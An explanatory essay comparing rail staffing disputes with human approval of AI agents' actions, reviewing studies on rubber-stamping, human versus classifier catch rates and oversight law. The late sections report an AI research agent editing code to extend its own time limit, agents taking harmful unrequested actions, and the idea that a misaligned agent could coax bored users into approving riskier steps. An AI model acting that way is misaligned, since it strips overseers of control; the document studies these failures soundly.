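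The bill would have forced the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, to put conductors back on trains that already ran without them. These are the shuttles and some services on the A, G, M and 5 lines, mostly late at night or at weekends. Reinvent Albany and its allies estimated that this would cost up to $10 million a year. Their letter also includes an estimate that the MTA could save $442 million a year by using one-person crews on the whole system. The bill would have ruled out that saving, but the MTA wasn't making it anyway.

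Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 19 December 2025. Her memo gave the $10 million cost, the resulting cuts to service, and the risk that the MTA would get less benefit from its new trains and signals. It also addressed safety directly, stating that "OPTO is safe", according to Streetsblog's *Hochul Vetoed Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains*. (OPTO is short for one-person train operation.)

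The veto barely changed who was on the trains. John Chiarello, president of Local 100 of the Transport Workers Union, responded that "our contract prohibits the further unilateral expansion of the practice". An arbitrator had already enforced that clause against the MTA, which took conductors off L trains in 2005 and gave operators screens to check the doors. The arbitrator ordered the conductors back that August, and ruled in February 2006 that the agency's wider plan would also break the agreement, according to Newman (2006).

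So a contract requires the conductor, and the MTA has tried several times to negotiate that requirement away. Grynbaum (2009) reported that the MTA once dropped its demand for one-person crews, expecting the union to concede on health care in return. An arbitration panel found "no evidence" of such a deal, so the MTA got neither concession. In a later round it asked again for trains without conductors and the union refused, according to TWU Local 100's *Leadership Discusses Record-High $870 Million Contract With Members Across the Transit System*.

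These episodes suggest that the MTA values one-person operation mainly because it saves money, and would give it up for a similar saving elsewhere. The union's motives are less clear. It may be defending jobs, safety or both.

The union expected another attempt in 2026, as its contract was due to expire that May. The MTA declined to present any demands when talks opened on 9 April, according to LaborPress' *TWU 100 Delivers Demands to Bosses in Kickoff to Contract Bargaining* (2026). The two sides later reached a tentative deal with raises of 4% and 4.5% over two years, but the union's executive committee rejected it on 20 November. Two union sources attributed the rejection to tougher penalties for chronic absenteeism, not to any issue involving conductors, according to The Chief's *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee* (2026).

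Chiarello took the deal to the larger executive board anyway. On 25 November the board was still reviewing it, and The Chief reported that approval was unlikely. New York's Triborough Amendment generally requires public employers to follow an expired contract until a new one replaces it, so the limits on one-person operation should continue in the meantime.

The bill's supporters have also tried again, with the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9586A* (2026), which would require a conductor except where the MTA is already allowed to run trains without one. This exception removes the $10 million objection, but the bill would still block any expansion of service without conductors. The new bill was in a Senate committee in June.

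### Does the conductor make the subway safer?

The stated reason for the 2025 bill was safety. Its opening section describes conductors as first responders who help passengers in tunnels, on bridges and after terrorist attacks. Conductors do perform some of this work. According to NYC Central Labor Council's *Track-Power Chaos Shows Need To Preserve 2-Person Train Crews*, conductors and operators evacuated passengers together when a power failure and then a flood stopped trains.

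Two passengers describe other benefits of having a conductor in the Transport Workers Union's *New Push for NY Legislation Requiring Two-Person Crews on Subway Trains* (2026). Dustin Jones, who uses a wheelchair, has travelled only in the conductor's car for 15 years so that he can knock on the window if something goes wrong. Rasheta Bunting, who is blind, has been on three trains that had to be evacuated between stations. For both of them, reaching help in another car could be dangerous.

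Opponents reply that conductors do less than the bill implies. On modern trains they work in closed cabs away from the passengers, who already have call buttons to reach the operator. The Effective Transit Alliance also points out that the bill's estimate of over 10,000 passengers on each rush-hour train far exceeds a train's capacity of about 2,400. The error doesn't refute the evacuation argument, since 2,400 people are still a lot for one operator to lead out of a tunnel.

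The Manhattan Institute's *The $442 Million Question* mentions a Q train passenger who died in 2022 after the doors caught his clothing and the train dragged him. The train had a conductor, so the death, like the coat caught in a Docklands train at Bank, shows that staff can miss something, but it doesn't show how many similar accidents conductors have prevented.

New York's one-person trains have run since 1997 without safety problems, according to the Effective Transit Alliance. But most of them are no more than half the normal length, and the Alliance argues that watching a half-length train from one end is no harder than watching a full-length one from the middle. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how one-person operation would work on a full-length train at rush hour. The L train experiment, with cameras on the platforms, would have been a better test if it had lasted.

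The strongest evidence that the union's position doesn't depend entirely on safety is a remark by its international president, John Samuelsen. "It doesn't really matter to us what the data shows," he told the New York Times, as the Manhattan Institute reports, though he added that conductors make journeys "visibly safer". A memo accompanying the bill also warned of job losses, according to the Effective Transit Alliance. The Alliance's conclusion that safety was mostly a cover goes too far, because people can want to protect both jobs and passengers.

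### What 400 lines can establish

Researchers at New York University's Marron Institute collected data on more than 400 transit lines during the dispute. Only 6% had two operators, and the rest had one or none, according to the Marron Institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor*. The New York Times reported that the lines were in more than a dozen countries in Europe, Asia and North America. Reinvent Albany's *94% of World's Subways Operated by One Person* (2025) gives the same percentage but says the report covered the world's 270 biggest lines, so the total is uncertain.

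The data are strong evidence that a busy metro can function without a second crew member. They don't prove that one-person operation is equally safe, because they count lines rather than accidents. Every city could be accepting a small extra risk to save money. Railways are also more likely to remove the second person where platforms are straight, cameras are good and stations have staff, so the 94% may include few lines with New York's difficulties.

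The lines aren't independent of each other either. Six per cent of the 400 lines is 24, and the Effective Transit Alliance thinks only three systems still use two-person crews: the New York subway, the PATH trains to New Jersey, and Toronto. If so, the 24 lines reflect about three decisions, one of which is the decision in dispute. Comparing injuries per million boardings before and after lines removed their conductors would be much more informative, even if the comparison covered only ten lines.

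The bill also does badly on the fourth question, since it would have required conductors whatever technology the MTA installed. The 2026 version would rule out trains with nobody aboard, but it defines a conductor as someone other than the driver, so a driverless train with a conductor might be legal, much like those on the Docklands Light Railway. The Effective Transit Alliance's claim that the bill would have made automation illegal on new lines therefore seems slightly too strong.

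### Guards on British trains

British railways had similar disputes from 2016, mostly over whether the driver or a guard should control the doors. The RMT, the union that represents most guards, argued that trains needed a second person trained in safety. Several train companies wanted drivers to operate the doors using cameras.

The Office of Rail and Road reviewed this way of working on Southern's trains in early 2017 and concluded that drivers could operate the doors safely if the railway provided suitable equipment, proper procedures and competent staff. The badly angled camera at Bank shows why these conditions matter. A driver at the front of a twelve-car train needs a camera for checks that a guard on the platform can make without one.

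Having a guard doesn't guarantee a safe departure. In 2011 a guard at James Street station in Liverpool signalled a Merseyrail train to leave while a 16-year-old girl was leaning against it. She fell between the train and the platform and died, and a jury later convicted the guard of manslaughter. The case is also an uncomfortable example of liability, since the guard went to prison for an error that better equipment might have prevented.

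One of the clearest union victories came later, at Merseyrail. Merseytravel, the region's public transport body, ordered new trains assuming that drivers would control the doors and guards would no longer be needed. The RMT began strikes in 2017, and in 2018 the two sides agreed in principle to keep a guard on every new train. The trains entered passenger service in 2023.

On the sorting test, the Merseyrail guards are there because of an agreement. They kept their posts when trains designed to run without them arrived, which suggests a reason other than capability. But a guard can still help a passenger with a ramp, deal with a fight or lead an evacuation, and passengers benefit from this whether or not it was the reason the strike was settled.

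The South Western Railway dispute is odder because the company apparently didn't plan to remove any guards. According to a reader's comment on *New York Isn’t Special* (2025), a post on the transport blog Pedestrian Observations, the company would still have scheduled a guard on every train but wanted to be able to run the train if the guard didn't turn up. The commenter counts 74 days of industrial action between 2017 and 2020.

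A blog comment is weak evidence, but if it is right, the disagreement was about whether a train could leave without a guard, not how many guards to employ. For passengers, the alternative to a train with no guard is no train at all, which in most cases is surely worse. For the union, a rule that trains can't run without guards means that a strike by guards can stop the service, so it has a reason to defend the rule even if nobody's job is at immediate risk.

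### Washington switches off automatic driving

Washington's Metro opened in 1976 with trains that could partly drive themselves, though an operator has always been aboard. In 2009 two trains collided near Fort Totten station on the Red Line, killing nine people, and Metro switched automatic driving off. Automatic driving returned to the Red Line only in 2024 and to the other lines in 2025, according to *'The transit world is where innovation goes to die'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

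Investigators blamed the crash on a maintenance problem in the signalling system that keeps trains apart. In the rail table's terms, automatic protection had failed, but Metro responded by switching off automatic operation. This in effect moved the line from GOA2 to GOA1 and returned to staff functions that hadn't caused the crash.

Randy Clarke, who now runs Metro, also says the fault had nothing to do with the automatic driving system, which he compares to cruise control. But he says the crash "paralyzed" Metro's plans for years.

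Metro arguably had good reason to switch to manual driving at first. When a safety system has just failed without anyone noticing, managers may not know what else is wrong. A person driving by hand might also pay more attention than one who only monitors, and so see a stopped train sooner. But these reasons would justify manual driving only until engineers had found and fixed the fault, which shouldn't take 15 years.

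After that, the reasons are harder to separate. Public trust was probably one of them, since few managers would want to risk a second crash after turning automatic driving back on. Ageing equipment, money and more urgent repairs could also have caused the delay. No contract or statute seems to have prevented the change, unlike in New York. Metro had imposed the rule on itself and could lift it without anyone else's agreement, but the rule still lasted longer than many contracts do.

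In 2026, officials in Washington advanced a plan that could let computers fully control the Red Line. Los Angeles is reviewing the environmental impact of a new automated underground line through the Santa Monica Mountains. Both projects would take years and still face technical and financial problems. Honolulu already runs an elevated driverless line, which will be 19 miles long when complete.

Two of these three lines are new, which fits the idea that bargaining keeps crews in place, since a new line has no existing operators or conductors whose jobs are at risk. It fits an engineering explanation just as well, because designers can separate a new line from people and traffic from the start. Washington will be the more interesting case because it has to convert a working railway that already has a workforce and has had a fatal crash.

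Cost can also keep drivers in the cab. Automating an old line is expensive at the start and saves wages only later, so an authority that can't afford the conversion will keep its drivers even if the law allowed their removal and the union and the public accepted it. Someone applying the four questions could easily mistake this for a matter of legitimacy.

### What passengers say they want

The Transport Workers Union commissioned a poll of 1,517 transit riders in and around New York in February 2026, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The main results were:

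| Statement | Share of riders |
|---|---|
| Support a law requiring two-person crews | 87% |
| Believe uniformed conductors deter crime and harassment | 86% |
| Agree that two trained crew members are critical in emergencies | 84% |
| Oppose moving to one-person crews | 61% |
| Oppose fully automated trains | 61% |

The first and fourth results are somewhat inconsistent. If 87% of riders support the law and only 61% oppose one-person crews, at least 26% support banning these crews without saying they oppose them. Some may have no strong opinion and agree with whatever sounds safer. The 61% figure is probably the better guide to how many people would mind losing the conductor, and it is still a clear majority.

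One-person crews and fully automated trains met exactly the same opposition, which is also strange because a train with a driver seems a much smaller change than a train with nobody in the cab. Perhaps people were reacting to the loss of staff rather than to who or what was driving.

Also, only 52% of those interviewed were in New York City. Another 31% were in northern New Jersey and 17% on Long Island, and many of them may mostly use commuter trains that the bill wouldn't cover.

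A poll in Toronto gave a similar result. According to ATU Local 113, the union there, 64% of residents disapproved of a plan to remove the second crew member from subway trains, while 19% supported it. A union paid for this poll too. Unions choose which questions to ask and whether to publish the answers, though that doesn't make either result false.

Riders in New York want conductors mostly for reasons of performance, because they think conductors prevent crime and help in emergencies. Their acceptance could change if they came to believe that cameras, station staff or police did this better. Passengers can consider an arrangement rightful because they believe it works, so public acceptance and performance are less separate than the earlier definitions suggest.

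Neither poll measures whether people change their minds after riding trains without staff. New York would be a good place to ask, since the AirTrain to Kennedy Airport is already fully automated and many people who oppose automated subway trains must have used it. They may regard a short airport shuttle as different from a subway, or may never have thought about whether anyone was driving.

Copenhagen's managers eventually moved their stewards from the trains to the stations, which may suggest that passengers become more comfortable with driverless trains as they use them, but this is only indirect evidence of how passengers felt. A survey of current passengers could overstate public acceptance, because people who dislike a driverless line may stop using it. Researchers could test whether attitudes change by questioning the same people before and after a line loses its crew, including those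 who have stopped using it.

### How often is legitimacy the only reason?

In each of these cases, there may be reasons besides legitimacy for keeping the person or the manual work. This table includes the Docklands attendant for comparison.

| Case | Legitimacy | Safety or service work that remains | Other interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York conductor | Union contract, public support | Doors, evacuations, help for disabled passengers | Jobs, wage costs |
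| Merseyrail guard | Union agreement | Help for passengers, emergencies | Jobs, the power to stop trains by striking |
| Manual driving in Washington, 2009–2024 | Trust after a fatal crash | Possibly closer attention to the track | Repair costs, blame for another crash |
| Docklands attendant | Reassurance for passengers | Closing the doors, driving after a failure | Tickets |

Washington's Metro is probably the closest example of people being kept at the controls for reasons other than capability. It is hard to name a safety task that people did better by driving the trains themselves after engineers had fixed the signalling, and Metro eventually returned to automatic driving. Even there, money and maintenance may explain much of the delay in switching back.

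Agreements make train crew posts hard to remove in New York and on Merseyside, but the people in those posts still do useful work. The disagreement is over whether that work is worth the wages and whether station staff could do it instead. A contract can prevent a railway from testing either question, as it did on the L train in 2005.

Liability is the hardest reason to detect, because few railways would admit to employing someone to take the blame. The James Street guard's conviction shows that a member of staff can end up taking the blame, but not that Merseyrail kept guards for that purpose. The original plan to run trains without them suggests that it didn't.

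Four cases are too few to show how often crews are kept for reasons other than capability, especially as three of them became known through strikes, a political fight or a disaster. Railways that quietly removed or kept a guard don't make the news. The metros that run "attended GOA4" would be a better sample, because their lines already meet the requirements for running with nobody aboard. If researchers asked each of these metros the four questions, they could at least exclude the trains that need an attendant to close the doors, and count how many of the others have a better reason than habit for keeping one.

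## What does the rail record imply for people who approve AI agents' actions?

The Docklands attendant at Bank in 2017 was responsible for checking the doors, but his screens didn't show the door that had closed on a passenger's coat. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions can likewise be responsible for a check without having the information needed to make it. Whether approval makes the agent safer depends on which function the approver performs and whether they have the time, information and power to perform it.

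### What an approver does

People often call anyone who oversees an AI system a "human in the loop", but the term could refer to several jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists setting a goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, monitoring the work, intervening, inspecting the result and investigating an incident. Doing one of these jobs doesn't allow a person to do the others. Someone who approves a plan to delete old customer records, for example, can't tell from the plan that a later command will contain the wrong date. And if the agent asks for approval only after it has done something irreversible, it is just notifying the person.

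Some oversight happens before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the result. A developer who approves commands without reading them may therefore still have some control, for example by keeping the agent away from anything valuable.

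People who approve a coding agent's commands usually have enough power, since the agent can't run a command they refuse. They are more likely to lack time and information. The agent can wait for an answer, but it may ask for hundreds in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that the requests show commands rather than what the commands will do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py, which the request doesn't show.

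Passi and Singh (2026) likewise say in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, that a button for pausing an agent is useful only to someone who can tell what the agent has done and when to press it.

### How carefully people approve

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative, with a slight overlap between the two groups. The reports cover only mishaps, so they don't show how many others approval prevented.

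Many Claude Code users had stopped approving actions individually before Anthropic changed the default in August 2026. By then, according to Anthropic, 62% had either used the mode that bypasses almost all checks or turned off approval prompts for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Being careful about an agent's code doesn't seem to make developers careful about its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the others, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

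Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard about and how carefully they approved actions. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action. The survey used self-reports from an unrepresentative sample.

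Feng and colleagues call this "meaningless rubber stamping". They suggest that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could exploit this by gradually persuading a bored user to approve riskier actions.

### Whether people catch mistakes

Anthropic tested approval directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic ran the same commands past the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode. Its published figures give this breakdown:

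| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous ones, or 89.6%, so adding a person to the classifier would have helped very little. People also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

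Approvers may do better in real work, since the testers had no project of their own to protect and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make automatic review the default. But the gap is so large that the classifier would probably have outperformed more motivated reviewers too, at least on obviously dangerous commands.

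Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

People seem to do somewhat better at reviewing finished work, which is a different task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

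Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in their solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an employer can't rely on reviewers to say when they are unsure. Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

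A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the checks had failed in the task just before. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they fit the worry that railway staff become less alert when they watch a system that nearly always works.

Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that showed a web-browsing agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. With this display, the 12 participants found errors faster, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In an earlier test, participants had often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

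Approving a plan may work better than approving each step. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of overseeing an agent, with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies. These strategies helped people less in correcting such actions once they were visible, so the benefit came mostly from preventing mistakes.

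### When an overseer makes things worse

An approver who catches few errors might seem harmless, but there are two arguments that such a person can do damage.

The first concerns blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person absorbs the moral and legal responsibility when a complex system fails. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, summarises the idea as protecting the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

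Elish's argument fits some railway cases better than others. The guard convicted after the death at James Street had signalled the train to leave, so he had real control over what happened. The attendant at Bank would have fit the argument better if the investigators had blamed only him, because his employer already knew about the faulty screens.

Passi and Singh apply the idea to people who use AI agents. When OpenAI announced its agent mode for ChatGPT, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent asks permission before consequential actions. If a user then approves a harmful action without understanding it, the company can argue that the user is responsible because they approved it. Courts may not accept that argument, but an employer might when deciding whom to discipline.

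The second argument is that requiring human oversight may lead officials to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), observes that many laws let governments use algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decision. If people can't do this effectively, the rule makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable without fixing it.

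At Michigan's unemployment agency, human review more than halved the share of wrong fraud accusations, but 44% were still wrong. A rule that required only a human reviewer would have allowed that error rate. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

Both arguments are reasons to measure what the overseer achieves and not to treat the overseer's presence as proof of safety. Neither shows that removing the person would be better, and in Michigan it would have been much worse.

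### Consent, appeal and accountability

A person may also be needed for reasons other than catching errors. Even if an agent can choose flights better than its user, the user might still want to approve the purchase, because it is their money and their holiday. A more accurate classifier couldn't replace that consent.

Similarly, someone appealing a loan refusal may want to explain unusual circumstances to a person who can change the decision. There is also some evidence that people value human involvement in itself. Safin and Balta cite research by Diebel and colleagues in which people saw decisions left entirely to AI as less fair than decisions that a person and an AI made together. They also trusted the official responsible less when AI decided alone.

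But a person with no authority can't provide any of this. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people who work with AI systems, including five in banking. The banks' automated systems approved or refused loans, and employees had to explain the results to customers. One loan officer couldn't explain why only one of two friends in very similar situations got a loan. Others said the system gave them little way to take into account bankruptcies caused by medical bills or natural disasters.

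Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers remain accountable for decisions that the AI now makes. The customers could talk to someone but had almost no way to appeal. So consent, appeal and accountability require a person who can say no, change the result or explain it, even if that person is no more accurate than the machine.

### What European law requires

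Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some of those used in hiring, education and lending. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
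- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene in the system or stop it safely

Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These rules cover information and power quite well, but they cover time less thoroughly. A well-trained overseer with a stop button could still face hundreds of requests a day. The second item on the list also looks weak, because in Wu and colleagues' survey the developers who knew about problems approved actions less carefully. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so it is unclear whether a reviewer who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands would satisfy it.

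When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Two independent reviewers who each caught 13.6% of errors would together catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²).

Under the Act, Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that screened job applicants probably would.

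### The argument over keeping people in charge

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to do so and think that in many cases it should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about giving AI life-critical decisions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

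Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, while Axios stood by its report.

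Amodei's distinction is close to the one between performance and legitimacy. There is little reason to keep a person at the wheel if an AI drives more safely, but many people would object to an AI writing their laws, even if it wrote better ones than a parliament, because they haven't agreed to let it rule them. On a railway, a computer can drive the train while a city's elected representatives decide whether it should have a conductor, as they tried to in New York.

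The distinction is harder to apply to cases in between. For a bank, refusing a loan is a task, but the applicant may experience it as being governed by a machine. One refusal is far from governing society, but millions of such decisions could gradually amount to something similar without anyone having chosen it.

### Where the rail comparison fails

Train staff oversee a system with a narrow job and a long record. When a Docklands train left without its attendant in 2007, it stopped at the next station as usual. An agent without a supervisor is much less predictable and, unlike a train, may try to change the limits set for it. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI. When some of its experiments ran past the developers' time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

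Agents also fail in many more ways than trains do. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 types of failure, such as running for a long time without making progress. In a follow-up study, 73 users rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. Railways can install a sensor for a known problem, such as an object caught in a door, but a sensor is difficult to build for a failure that nobody has thought of, though a person might recognise such a failure as strange.

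Human approval of an agent's actions can still be useful, even though some metros run without drivers. Where there is no classifier, even a poor reviewer may be the only protection. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

People may also be best at catching errors that Anthropic's experiment didn't test. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked for. Only 34% intervened because of a risky or destructive command. A classifier can recognise a command that deletes a database, but it may not detect that the user wanted a quick fix rather than a redesign. This could help explain why Claude Code's users reject plans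 far more often than commands.

Approvers will probably prevent fewer errors as agents improve, partly because people pay less attention to a reliable system. Suppose an agent makes 10 serious errors in 10,000 actions and its approver catches 20% of them, stopping two and missing eight. Now suppose a better agent makes only one serious error in 10,000 actions and its less attentive approver has a 5% chance of catching it. On average, the approver stops 0.05 errors and misses 0.95. The second arrangement is much safer, even though the approver contributes almost nothing to its safety.

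Asking for fewer approvals might keep people more attentive. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible in a sample of almost a million that agents took through its developer interface. An agent that asked only about those would make 8 requests in 1,000 actions. However, Claude classified the actions, and some that looked reversible might not be. A company would still need sandboxes, backups or automatic review for the rest.

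### Performing, authorising and answering

The rail table has a single entry for each function. A function table can make the approver's position clearer by having three: who *performs* the function, who (if anyone) must *authorise* it before it can go ahead, and who *answers* for it by having to explain the result or bear the consequences.

| Function | Performs | Authorises | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
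| Final door check on a Docklands train | Attendant | Attendant | Attendant and railway |
| Risky command in Claude Code's Manual mode | Model | User | User |
| The same command in auto mode | Model | Classifier | User |
| Refusing a loan, in Lee and colleagues' interviews | System | System | Bank employee, to the customer |

The entries for who answers in Claude Code assume that an employer would hold the user responsible for the agent's work. If so, switching to auto mode takes away the user's authority over a command but leaves the user responsible for it. That may be a good trade, since the classifier is better than the user at spotting dangerous commands, but the user should know about it.

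A name that appears only in the last column suggests a moral crumple zone but doesn't prove there is one. A head of engineering who chose an agent, set its limits and could withdraw it may reasonably answer for its work without approving any of it, but the bank employees had none of those powers.

The entries in the "authorises" column need supporting evidence. For each person named there, a company could record how many requests the person receives per hour, what they see and what happens after they refuse one. It could also insert harmless fake requests, as Anthropic did, and count how many the person rejects.

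The company should also record what the approval is for. If a customer approves a payment to give consent, it doesn't matter that the customer is bad at spotting fraud, as long as someone or something else checks for it. But if the approval is the only check for fraud, a low catch rate is a serious problem.
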